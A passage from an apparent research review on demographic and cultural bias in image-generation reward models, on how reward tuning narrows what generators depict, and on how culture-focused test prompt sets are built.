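The choice of HPS version can't explain the conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite the paper that introduced HPSv2 but don't say which version they ran. The two versions differ greatly on gender, but on ethnicity both scored White people below an equal share in the FLUX test. There is no conflict over ImageReward, because Cai and colleagues did not test it.

One study reports a stark pattern and the other a faint one because they summarise scores differently. Ranks exaggerate small differences, since scores of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 get the same ranks as scores of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax does the opposite, but it keeps the groups in the same order for any one activity, so it can't by itself move White people from first place to last.

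The amount of background may matter too. In a portrait, the face fills the frame, while in a FLUX picture of somebody baking, the score also depends on the oven, the light and the cookies. Background details would weaken an effect of race, as the setting weakened the effect of gender in SocialCounterfactuals, but they should not reverse it. The ranking of races was consistent across all three collections, two of which show people in settings.

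That leaves the pictures themselves as the most likely cause. Cai and colleagues compared average scores for separately generated, unmatched pictures. When the prompt mentions a Middle Eastern person, FLUX can also change the kitchen, the clothes or the light, and the effect of any consistent change on the score will be counted as a preference about ethnicity. The researchers argue that their systematic prompts isolate the reward model from the generator's quirks, but this is true only if those quirks are the same for every group. A majority of three annotators confirmed the intended gender and ethnicity in 97 of the 100 pictures they checked, but this doesn't show that FLUX drew each group equally well.

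Scoring both sets of pictures with the same version of HPS would show whether the pictures explain the difference in results. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that reward scores depend on the race and gender of the person shown, but not that HPS favours White people in general.

### Tests that change the setting instead of the face

A test for culture should keep the people the same and change the food, dress, building or ritual, because culture is distinct from race and gender. For example, two families of Vietnamese descent, one in Hanoi and one in California, may look alike but eat different breakfasts.

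Some of the adjectives in the study by Abdel Magid and colleagues relate to culture. In SocialCounterfactuals, words about belief, such as "religious", "traditional" and "modern", produced some of the largest gaps in scores between races. But the pictures varied the person, so the result shows which faces a scorer associates with tradition, not how it scores pictures of actual traditions.

An earlier test, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), used image editing to vary nationality, religion, age, race and gender in pictures of 80 occupations. It counted a pair of pictures as fair if their scores differed by less than a threshold. HPSv2.1 passed on 55.0% of pairs, ImageReward on 40.9% and PickScore on 31.0%. These figures don't show which nationality or religion scored higher.

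The comparison between models is also doubtful. A fixed threshold is stricter for a model whose scores are more spread out. The other two measures in *MJ-Bench* divide the variation in scores by their average, which depends on where zero falls on the scale. For example, scores of 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2, a ratio of 1/2. Adding 5 to both scores lowers the ratio to 1/7 without changing the preference.

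Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the scores that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives to art from different cultures. The predictor rates an image's appearance without seeing any prompt, and developers have used it to select training images for generators such as Stable Diffusion. The researchers ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of the museum's European paintings, 21% scored 6 or higher, compared with 4% of its Asian art and 0.1% of its Islamic art. None of the 6,191 images in the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.

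Much of this difference may come from the type of object. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median. As Taylor and colleagues suggest, the predictor seems to score paintings and photographs higher than pictures of pots and statues. A fairer test would compare Islamic paintings with European ones. Whatever the reason for the low scores, a developer who filters images with this predictor will discard most pictures of objects from cultures whose art in the museum is largely three-dimensional.

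Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) provide the best available template for a matched cultural test in *Cultural Counterfactuals*. They used an image editor to place the same computer-generated person in real photographs of different religious, national and economic settings, producing nearly 60,000 images in about 10,300 sets. They chose real photographs because generated settings contained errors, such as mosques decorated with Christian crosses. To remove the effect of the person's appearance, they subtracted each person's average result across all settings from that person's result in each setting, then averaged the differences for each setting over people.

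Howard and colleagues tested chat models, not reward models. Some of those models described a person in a mosque as a "terrorist", so the setting alone can change how a model judges somebody. The same images and calculation would work for reward scores, but the researchers discarded photographs whose setting another model failed to recognise, including 69% of those meant to show economic status. This filtering probably keeps the most conventional view of each place, so a reward model could do well on these images and still fail on an ordinary kitchen in Hanoi.

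A test for the Vietnamese breakfast would need two prompts and two pictures of the same family at the same table, one with noodle soup and one with pancakes. Suppose the soup scores 0.5 below the pancakes for "a family having breakfast" and 0.1 below them for "a family having breakfast in Vietnam". Adding "in Vietnam" has then raised the soup's score relative to the pancakes', but not enough to put the soup ahead. Comparing the two gaps also cancels out any difference in how well the pictures are drawn, provided drawing quality affects the score equally under both prompts. None of the studies above ran this test on a reward model trained on human preferences.

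Newer reward models have not been tested even for race and gender preferences. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite HPSv3 and CycleReward but test neither, and Cai and colleagues test no HPS version later than HPSv2.1. Neither study covers RewardDance or HPSv3++. Results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones, since the update from HPSv2.0 to HPSv2.1 removed a large preference for men.

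## What optimising against these scores does to who and what is depicted

A small gap between two scores can cause a large change in what a generator draws. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the generator that best satisfies the usual tuning objective of average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

tuned probability of an image = base probability × exp(r / β) / Z

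Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Suppose that for "a family having breakfast" a base model draws pancakes half the time and noodle soup the other half, and the pictures with pancakes score 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds of pancakes become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the pictures show pancakes. With β at 0.05, 98% do. As β approaches zero, the generator draws only the highest-scoring picture.

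If soup and pancakes score the same, the formula keeps the original split between them, whether or not it is even. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) generated 100 pictures for the prompt "doctor" and found six women, and for "engineer" they found none. They argue that comparisons between single pictures can't reveal this kind of skew, because a picture of a male doctor is not wrong in itself. If raters liked pictures of male and female doctors equally, the resulting reward would keep the ratio at 94 men to 6 women.

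### Changing the noise to raise the score

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied noise optimisation with an existing method called ReNO, which works on generators that produce a picture in a single step. It looks for the starting noise ε that gives the highest reward:

ε* = argmax over ε of R(G(ε, p), p)

G is the generator, p the prompt and R the reward model. The program repeats this update 100 times:

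new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)]

The step size is η, and K is a regularisation term that discourages unusual noise. The factor λ sets the weight of the reward, and a negative λ lowers the score instead of raising it. The researchers ran this on the generators SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α.

Their main experiment starts with a picture of, say, an Asian woman working as a doctor, and tests whether she still looks like an Asian woman after the score has gone up. The prompt mentions neither race nor gender. Random noise rarely gives such a starting picture, since the generators draw little demographic variety for neutral prompts, so the researchers searched for suitable noise:

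1. They combined 15 occupations with four races and two genders, which gives 120 combinations. For each one, the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures from an explicit prompt such as "photo of an Asian female doctor".
2. Beginning with random noise and a prompt that named only the gender and job, they adjusted the noise for 200 steps. Each step made the picture more similar to the references and to matching descriptions, and less similar to unwanted ones, as measured by CLIP.
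3. They continued for another 200 steps with the gender removed from the prompt.
4. A classifier labelled the race and gender of the person in the resulting picture.
5. ReNO then raised the reward under the neutral prompt, and the classifier labelled the new picture.

The classifier uses portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. It averages the CLIP representations of the portraits in each of eight groups and assigns a new picture to the group with the nearest average.

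Optimising with HPS turned 89.2% of the pictures labelled non-White into pictures labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Under both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people became pictures labelled White. Pictures labelled White at the start almost always kept that label.

Optimising against ImageReward also changed the label from "female" to "male" for more than 39% of the pictures of women, and optimising against CLIP did so for more than 26%. The prompts may not have been gender-neutral, because eight of the 15 occupations have a context phrase with a slot for "her" or "his", as in a chef cooking in "her" kitchen. The published templates don't make clear how the researchers filled that slot in the neutral prompts. The race results don't have this problem.

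### Whether the reward caused the change

The unusual starting noise could explain part of the result. Finding noise that made these generators draw an Asian woman for "photo of a doctor" took 400 search steps, so almost any later change to the noise might bring back the doctor the generator usually draws. If that doctor is White, pictures of other people will tend to become White and pictures of White people will stay as they are, regardless of which images the reward scores higher.

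The direction of the reward affects who is depicted. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people kept their labels more often, and with HPS and ImageReward, more pictures of other people changed to "Black". If the generator simply returned to its default whenever the noise changed, lowering the score should have produced White people too.

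It is less clear which features of the picture affect the reward. Raising a preference score may brighten the picture and clean up the face, while lowering it may darken or distort them, and either change could affect the label. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried classifying people by skin tone and found the estimates highly sensitive to lighting and shading. Their CLIP-based classifier could have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

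They also included a neutral baseline, Incompression, which depends only on fine detail in the image and has no training data. It could show how often labels change when the noise changes for reasons unrelated to people. If it turned 10% of non-White pictures White, nearly all of the HPS effect would remain, but at 70% little would. The written results give no percentage for this baseline. Its descriptions also conflict. In the main text it increases fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards reducing it.

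CLIP is a rough substitute because it was never trained on preference data. The 53-point difference between HPS and CLIP is therefore better evidence about preference training than the 89.2% alone. But the researchers used ReNO's default weights, which range from 0.01 for CLIP to 5.0 for HPS. These weights partly correct for the scores' different scales, but they don't ensure that each scorer changes the image by the same amount.

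Another problem is that CLIP was used for both the search and the labelling. The search may find pictures with details that CLIP associates with Black women but that a person would hardly notice. Optimisation could then erase those details and change the label without changing whom a human viewer sees. The researchers reduced this risk by using different versions of CLIP for the search and the classifier, but the versions may share many associations. HPS was built from CLIP, but ImageReward was built from another network, BLIP, and gave a similar result, so a quirk of CLIP is unlikely to explain everything. Asking people to label a sample of the pictures before and after optimisation would settle this more directly.

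The differences between the reward models' effects also fit their scores. HPS and ImageReward, which ranked pictures of White people highest in the matched test, changed the most labels. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not name PickScore among the models that moved people towards White, and its scores differed less by race. The evidence supports a real shift towards White faces from optimising against HPS and ImageReward, but 89.2% and 76.1% are unreliable measures of its size.

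### Sexualised pictures

In a separate experiment, optimising with PickScore raised the share of pictures that a detector flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With PixArt-α, the overall rise was 25 points. The prompts named the person's gender and sometimes also a race and an activity, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike".

The detector sorts pictures into four levels, and Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above "neutral", so the flagged pictures include mild cases. They therefore also measured bare skin on the body as a share of the visible person. Optimising against PickScore increased that share 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

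This result is better supported than the one about race. The prompts stated the gender, so the experiment didn't need the noise search, and two separate measures support the finding. The cause is uncertain. The sexual content in Pick-a-Pic may have contributed, but ImageReward and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor produced a similar gender difference with SD-Turbo. The effect matters for cultural prompts even when the images aren't explicit, because a small change in clothing can make a picture of a wedding or a prayer look wrong to people who know the custom.

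### Tuning a video generator

Cai and colleagues changed a video generator's weights instead of its starting noise. They began with VCM-VC2, which its developers distilled from the video model VideoCrafter-2 by training it to reproduce the slower model's output in fewer steps. Cai and colleagues added a reward to this training, so that each update also raised the score of individual video frames. They made three tuned versions, one each with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore.

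To see whom the models depicted by default, the researchers reused their 42 activities in prompts about "a person" and made ten videos for each with different random seeds, giving 420 videos per model. Three vision-language models labelled ethnicity in 16 frames from each video, and majority votes combined these labels into one per video.

The published ethnicity figures need correcting before they can be used to compare models. Cai and colleagues subtract an equal share of 1/7 from each group's share, so no result can be lower than −0.143. Yet their table gives −0.429 for Middle Eastern people after tuning with HPSv2.1.

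The numbers do fit an equal share of one divided by the number of groups that appeared in each model's videos. After tuning with HPSv2.1, for example, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared, with deviations of +0.4286 and −0.4286. Adding 1/2 gives shares of 0.9286 and 0.0714, which correspond to 390 and 30 videos out of 420. The same calculation gives whole or very nearly whole numbers of videos for all eight models, and each model's total is 420. All figures in this table are arithmetic from the published deviations:

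| Model | Reward used in tuning | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino | White share | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 | None | 374 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 89.0% | 4 |
| VCM-VC2, tuned | HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.7% | 2 |
| VCM-VC2, tuned | HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92.9% | 2 |
| VCM-VC2, tuned | PickScore | 371 | 36 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 88.3% | 5 |
| ModelScope | None | 407 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 96.9% | 5 |
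| InstructVideo | HPSv2.0 | 413 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 98.3% | 5 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | None | 374 | 19 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 89.0% | 5 |
| T2V-Turbo-V1 | HPSv2.1 and two video models | 373 | 43 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 88.8% | 4 |

The last four rows cover existing models. InstructVideo is a tuned version of ModelScope, and T2V-Turbo-V1 is a tuned version of VideoCrafter-2. No model produced a video labelled Indian or Southeast Asian. Cai and colleagues explain their measure using a figure of about 91% White for ModelScope, but this figure also relies on the 1/7 baseline. The corrected share is 96.9%.

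The correction reverses one of the study's conclusions. Under HPSv2.1, the White share rose from 89.0% to 92.9%, but Cai and colleagues report that the balance for White people improved, because the deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The deviation fell only because the number of groups dropped from four to two. Their significance tests for the White deviation have the same fault. The −0.4352 they cite as a fall in Latino representation under HPSv2.1 is listed in their table as the change in the gender score for Latino people.

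None of the three rewards clearly changed the White share. Compared with the base model, it fell by 2.4 percentage points with HPSv2.0, rose by 3.8 with HPSv2.1 and fell by 0.7 with PickScore. If the videos are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 2.3, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The HPSv2.1 result is close to the usual significance threshold, but it is one of three comparisons. Each prompt was also used for ten videos, so a change in one or two activities could account for much of the rise. Simpson's diversity index, which doesn't depend on the faulty baseline, did not change significantly with any reward (p = 0.52, 0.06 and 0.92).

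### The rarest groups

Changes among the smaller groups are harder to dismiss as chance. The base model produced 12 videos of people who were neither White nor Middle Eastern, the PickScore version produced 13, and the two HPS versions produced none. If each of 12 such videos were equally likely to come from the base model or a tuned one, all 12 would come from the same model only about 0.05% of the time.

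That probability overstates the evidence because the 12 videos could come from only two of the 42 prompts, and the grouping of people was chosen after the counts were known. A second table in the study implies five groups for the base model and three for the HPSv2.1 version, so one or two videos can change how many groups appear.

The labels may also have changed because the faces became clearer. Only 57% of the base model's videos kept the same ethnicity label in all 16 frames. Tuning raised this to 71% with HPSv2.0, 83% with HPSv2.1 and 76% with PickScore. Cai and colleagues warn that tuning could make biased portrayals more consistent. That could be true, but some of the rare labels in the base model's videos may have been mistakes about blurry faces.

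These results seem to conflict with the noise experiment. If tuning with HPS had turned 89.2% of the base model's 46 non-White videos White, only about five non-White videos would remain, but the HPSv2.0 version produced 56 and the HPSv2.1 version 30. Video tuning might have a weaker effect than noise optimisation, but the studies' different racial categories may explain more of the discrepancy. The classifier in the noise experiment had no Middle Eastern category, so it would have had to label Middle Eastern people White, Latino, Black or Asian. If it labelled them White, the White share would be 97.1% for the base model and 100% for both HPS versions. The two studies' results may therefore be more consistent than they appear from the headline figures.

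Videos showing East Asian people fell from 21 with VideoCrafter-2 to 3 with T2V-Turbo-V1. Much of this drop may have come from distillation, which makes the model faster, rather than from the reward. VCM-VC2, which developers distilled from VideoCrafter-2 without any reward, produced only 7 such videos.

The reward models' scores only partly predicted which groups the tuned generators would depict more often. HPSv2.0 gave Middle Eastern people its highest scores in the FLUX test, and the generator tuned on it drew them more often. HPSv2.1 scored Latino people highest, yet none appeared in the main results for the generator tuned on it. Perhaps tuning had few or no examples to reinforce, since the base model's 420 videos included no Latino people either. Tuning might likewise fail to produce a dish the base model never draws, however highly the reward model scores it.

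### A much larger change in gender

Gender changed far more than ethnicity. Cai and colleagues measured it with 294 prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender. Adding 1 to their gender score and halving the result gives the share of men, which was about 90% for the base model. Optimising against HPSv2.0 raised the share to 96%, while optimising against HPSv2.1 lowered it to 61% and against PickScore to 69%. All three changes are significant at p < 0.001.

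The shifts match the direction of the reward models' own scores, which strongly favoured men with HPSv2.0 and slightly favoured women with HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Score gaps of only about a tenth of a standard deviation accompanied falls of more than 20 percentage points in the share of men. The formula at the start of this section allows such amplification when β is small, though Cai and colleagues did not tune with that exact objective. In their further tests with deliberately one-sided reward models, the gender balance also shifted in the intended directions.

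However, the choice of reward model alone does not predict the result. T2V-Turbo-V1 also used HPSv2.1, together with two models that compare videos with text, and the share of men in its videos rose from about 88% to 92%. The other rewards or differences in training must have outweighed whatever made HPSv2.1 favour women in the controlled experiment.

### Loss of variety in tuned image generators

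For still images, the clearest comparisons between base and tuned models concern overall visual variety. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt, then adjusts each image's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

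The researchers measured variety with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. DRIFT, in the last column, is their own method for preserving variety.

| Generator and reward | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.570 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.574 |
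| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.469 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.446 |

GRPO removed between 40% and 49% of the variety with both generators and both rewards, and other measures of variety also fell. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, the KL penalty restored only about a tenth of what GRPO removed.

Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty helps so little because, during training, the program can apply it only to pictures the current generator produces. Once tuning makes noodle soup rare, few training samples contain it, so the penalty has little chance to bring it back. The penalty therefore misses most of what has already disappeared, although in theory it covers everything the base model could draw.

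DRIFT keeps more variety than plain GRPO by adding a reward for pictures that differ from others in their group, adding noise to the prompt's internal representation, and training on pictures with less extreme scores. It also reached a higher PickScore or HPSv2 reward. Because DRIFT uses DreamSim during training, its DreamSim results somewhat overstate its variety, but it also beat GRPO on the three measures it did not train on. Generators tuned with DRIFT still had much less DreamSim variety than the base models.

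The choice of algorithm matters in other work too. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, with a variant called LOOP on prompts for a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO gave the least varied pictures for all four animals. LOOP with four samples per prompt achieved a higher aesthetic reward and more variety. This is a narrow test, but it shows that a higher score doesn't always require less variety. None of these comparisons includes Diffusion-DPO, so they don't show how much variety it removes.

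A fall in DreamSim variety doesn't show what has disappeared. A hundred pictures of breakfast could become less varied because they lost their unusual camera angles or because they lost every dish except pancakes. Tests for lost content may miss the loss of dishes. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* separates "diversity collapse", in which pictures become alike, from "semantic collapse", in which their content becomes unrecognisable. It checks for semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. If those models already score pancakes above noodle soup, their scores won't show that the soup has gone.

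### No direct test on cultural prompts

No published study appears to compare a base image generator with a reward-tuned version of the same generator on cultural or non-English prompts. Cai and colleagues come closest, because they kept the base model constant and changed the reward. But their prompts describe the activity and setting in detail, including the smell of vanilla in the kitchen. Their labels record only the person, so the ethnicity results would be the same even if a model replaced every local dish with cookies.

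Studies with cultural prompts usually test finished generators. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) finds substantial cultural bias in five models across six countries, but it tests the models as released, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collects detailed human judgements, including flags for stereotypes, but uses one image per model for each prompt, which is too few to measure variety.

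Strong reward tuning made pictures for the same prompt more alike in every setting that Liu and colleagues tested, so there is still reason to expect some homogenisation within a culture. Their results don't show which depictions of the culture will remain. If PickScore gives the highest scores to a tidy Hanoi flat with bowls of phở, tuning could remove both the conical hats and the street stalls, making the pictures less stereotyped but also less varied.

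## How culture-focused test prompts are assembled

To test whether tuning replaces noodle soup with pancakes, researchers need prompts that leave the generator free to draw either. Several research groups have written sets of English prompts about particular cultures and nearly always used them to compare finished generators. Researchers could also give the same prompts to a base model, its tuned version and a reward model.

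Whoever writes a culture-focused prompt set must decide which countries and subjects to cover, where to get the facts, who drafts the prompts, and who checks them. These decisions determine which failures the test can detect.

### Countries and subjects

*CulturalFrames* takes its ten countries from different zones of the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The countries are India, China, Japan, Iran, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Canada, Poland and Germany. They span five continents, but the zones are based on people's values, not on how often a country appears in preference data.

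Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) tried to contrast well-covered countries with badly covered ones in CultDiff, the benchmark from their paper *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*. They counted countries as overrepresented if they were Western and rich or ranked high on an index of power in Asia, and as underrepresented if their main language had few digital resources. When raters compared the generated pictures with real photographs, the results mostly followed these labels. South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and Mexico usually ranked in the top half, and Azerbaijan and Ethiopia mostly in the lower half. China was in the overrepresented group, but its raters often gave the generated pictures some of the lowest marks of any country. Each country had only three raters, so strict marking could explain this.

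Covering more countries usually means fewer prompts for each. *CulturalFrames* has 90 to 110 prompts per country, while *CuRe* (2025) covers 64 countries with 300 dishes, buildings, garments and other items, or fewer than five per country. If a generator fails on half of a country's prompts, the standard error of the measured failure rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of prompts. That is about 5 percentage points with 98 prompts and 22 points with five. A set like *CuRe* can therefore compare large groups of countries, but it can hardly tell whether tuning made pictures of Vietnam worse.

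The choice of subject matters even more for reward tuning. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the subjects that earlier sets covered, and food, buildings and art recur in them. These have names and photographs, so it is fairly easy to check whether a generator drew them correctly. But a prompt for "a bowl of phở" tests only whether the generator can draw phở, while "a family having breakfast in Vietnam" tests which dish it draws when none is named. Tuning could change that dish completely while leaving the generator able to draw phở on request.

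Prompts about abstract values leave what the image should show almost entirely open. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023) takes concepts such as thrift and independence from the World Values Survey and similar sources. The results can show what a generator associates with a country, but a rater has little basis for calling a picture of thrift wrong.

Activities fall between objects and values. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) gives the example of eating at home in Iran, where people may sit at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, a cloth spread for the meal. An image of either is correct, but an image with the food on the table and the family on the floor is not. Unlike a list of dishes, a prompt about an activity can therefore test whether a generator arranges people and objects correctly.

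### From a custom in India to a finished prompt

*CulturalFrames* takes its facts from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website about the cultures of the country's migrant populations. The site relies on interviews with community members, and cultural experts check it. The researchers chose five subjects that pictures can show and that the site covers for most countries: family, greetings, etiquette, religion and dates of significance. They turned the text into prompts in four steps.

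1. They split the text on each subject into paragraphs.
2. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, one paragraph at a time and asked for two prompts. Each prompt had to describe a realistic scene, stay close to the paragraph and make the country recognisable. The limit was 15 words, or 12 for family and dates of significance. If a paragraph contained nothing that a picture could show, GPT-4o was to return "N/A".
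3. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini checked the drafts, and the researchers discarded those that were too abstract, culturally wrong or impossible to draw.
4. Three people who knew the culture answered yes or no to whether the scene occurs there and fits its values. A prompt needed at least two yes votes.

The researchers began with a small batch and added its accepted and rejected prompts to the instructions as examples for later batches. The final set has 983 prompts.

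One of the Atlas assertions about India is that people should greet the eldest or most senior person first, and that some touch an elder's feet as a sign of respect. From this, GPT-4o wrote the prompts "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple" and "Indian village elder blessing children during harvest festival". GPT-4o added the temple, the village and the harvest festival, which are not in the published assertion, despite instructions to keep to the source.

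The first of these prompts also makes the custom an explicit expectation, so a generator can follow it without knowing how Indian children greet their grandparents. "Grandchildren greeting their grandfather in India" would have tested that knowledge. The researchers told GPT-4o not to name the rule being tested in prompts about etiquette and family, but they gave no such instruction for greetings. The prompt still has some implicit expectations, such as bare feet, since visitors to a Hindu temple take off their shoes.

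Scores can depend heavily on what a prompt leaves out. In one experiment, the researchers had Gemini expand the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country by spelling out objects, family roles and settings that generators tend to omit. The average score from VIEScore, an automatic judge, rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Because the researchers chose prompts with low scores, some of the rise could be regression to the mean. The expanded prompts also test whether a generator can draw details on request rather than whether it supplies them unasked. Imagen 3, one of the four generators in the study, expands prompts by default, so it had more help than the others.

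### What a majority of three lets through

The vote by local people can catch mistakes that language models miss, but it favours customs that most of the country knows. If a share q of possible voters would accept a prompt, and the three vote independently, it passes with probability

3q² − 2q³

Suppose 90% of people in Vietnam would accept a prompt about noodle soup for breakfast, but only 30% would accept one about clam rice, a breakfast dish from Huế. If a prompt needs approval from at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers, the noodle soup prompt would pass 97% of the time and the clam rice prompt 22%. A set filtered this way will contain fewer regional customs than its source, so it will be less able to detect when an image generator stops depicting them.

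The vote also does little to protect minorities. One *CulturalFrames* prompt is about Sikh children learning Gurbani, the Sikh scriptures, in an Indian classroom. Sikhs are under 2% of India's population, so a random panel of three Indians would include a Sikh only about 5% of the time.

The yes-or-no question covers both whether a scene occurs in the culture and whether it fits the culture's values, so voters could reject a common practice because they disapprove of it. The vote also does not test whether a prompt is specific enough to judge. One accepted prompt, "Traditional African ceremony in KwaZulu Natal province", does not name the ceremony.

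### Lists and templates

Writing prompts from a list of objects takes less work than turning paragraphs into scenes. *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024) introduced CUBE, which uses structured knowledge bases and language models to collect dishes, landmarks and art from eight countries. It has 1,000 prompts about particular items and a separate collection of about 300,000 items for measuring how varied the pictures are when the prompt is vague. Bayramli and colleagues compiled 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 foods for each of ten countries from Wikipedia, heritage websites and travel platforms. They put the names into templates such as "A panoramic view of {landmark} in {country}, realistic."

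*CuRe* varies how much information its prompts give about an item. A prompt can ask for "jiaozi", "jiaozi, a type of dumpling" or "jiaozi, from China", or it can include both details. If a generator fails on the bare name but succeeds with the full description, it can draw the dish but doesn't recognise the word. For example, one generator mistook the Venezuelan dish pabellón criollo for a pavilion. If the full description fails too, the generator probably can't draw the item. In tests of reward tuning, the bare names would show whether tuning weakens the link between a word and a dish, and the full descriptions would show whether it leaves the generator unable to draw the dish at all.

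A template can also name only a nationality. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) studied pictures of people from 135 nationalities. They began with existing lists of stereotypes and separated attributes that a picture can show, such as a hat, from those it can't, such as a reputation for generosity. The lists let them check the same associations in many countries, but this method can't find a stereotype that nobody has listed. For example, an image generator may place every Vietnamese family in front of rice terraces, even if no list includes that association.

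*Exposing Blindspots* crosses 36 subjects with six countries and three versions of the prompt, one "traditional", one "modern" and one that specifies no era, for a total of 648 combinations. The version with no era is the most useful for finding stereotypes, because old-fashioned clothes are correct when the prompt asks for "traditional" clothing. The other two show whether a generator can draw both eras when asked. If it draws a modern Nigerian house on request but a mud hut when the prompt specifies no era, it is able to draw the modern house but defaults to the stereotype.

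The researchers also used prompts that named no country. The resulting pictures scored 0.892 against pictures of the United States on a similarity measure based on how the pictures cluster, where 1 is the maximum. Chinese and Korean pictures scored 0.888 against each other. In all five generators, the pictures from prompts with no country also tended to look modern, as the American ones did. Running the same prompts before and after tuning would show whether tuning strengthens this American default.

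In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) combine a person from one country with a landmark from another. Their set crosses five nationalities, three age groups, two genders and 25 landmarks, giving 750 combinations. They used both simple prompts and more detailed ones from MosAIG, their system of cooperating language-model agents. Two generators produced 9,000 pictures from prompts in several languages, or 12 for each combination, which suggests that the set also includes people at landmarks in their own country. Mixed scenes can show whether the generator changes the person to suit the place, for example by turning a Vietnamese visitor to the Golden Gate Bridge into a White American.

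To build the CULTIVate benchmark, Malakouti and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 576 activities in 16 countries from the Cultural Atlas and Wikipedia. They put each activity into the template "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}." The fixed wording prevents a language model from adding details such as a temple or a harvest festival to the prompt. But the benchmark includes only one wedding and one funeral for each country, compared with several dances and games. To test whether tuning makes a country's different kinds of wedding look alike, researchers would have to generate many pictures from the one wedding prompt.

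In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write captions without a source text. They gave it a list of mistakes that a generator trained on English data might make with Chinese culture, including stereotyping and ignoring ethnic minorities, and asked for captions likely to cause them. They picked and checked five, then had GPT-4 write more from random samples of the growing collection. This produced 9,889 captions, of which they sampled 500 for human evaluation and named the result C3. Because they asked GPT-4 for difficult captions, the failure rate on C3 doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests about China go wrong.

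| Set | Countries | Prompts | Content | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 8 | 1,000 | Dishes, landmarks, art | Match with the prompt, realism, variety |
| CultDiff | 10 | 1,500 | Landmarks, clothing, food | Similarity to photographs, match with the description, realism |
| CuRe | 64 | 300 items in several wordings | Buildings, art, celebrations, fashion, food, famous people | Whether the item looks typical of the country, similarity to photographs, offensiveness, stereotypes |
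| ViSAGe | 135 | Not listed | People by nationality | Stereotypes, offensiveness |
| Exposing Blindspots | 6 | 648 (arithmetic) | 36 subjects in three versions | Similarity between countries, traditional or modern look |
| Bhalerao and colleagues | 5 | 750 combinations (arithmetic) | People at landmarks | Match with the prompt, quality, appeal, knowledge of landmarks, consistency across groups |
| CULTIVate | 16 | 576 | Social activities | Expected, unsupported and exaggerated details, variety |
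| C3 | 1 | 500 | Chinese scenes | Cultural fit, objects and their placement, match with the caption, appeal, coherence |
| CulturalFrames | 10 | 983 | Customs and occasions | Explicit and implicit expectations, quality, stereotypes, overall score |

*CulturalFrames* uses one picture per prompt from each generator. To see what this misses, its researchers made four pictures per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the four are effectively different. The average was 1.5. For each of 20 prompts where raters had already found a cultural mistake, at least three of the four pictures repeated it. One picture may therefore be enough to find a persistent mistake.

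### Stereotypes in the source material

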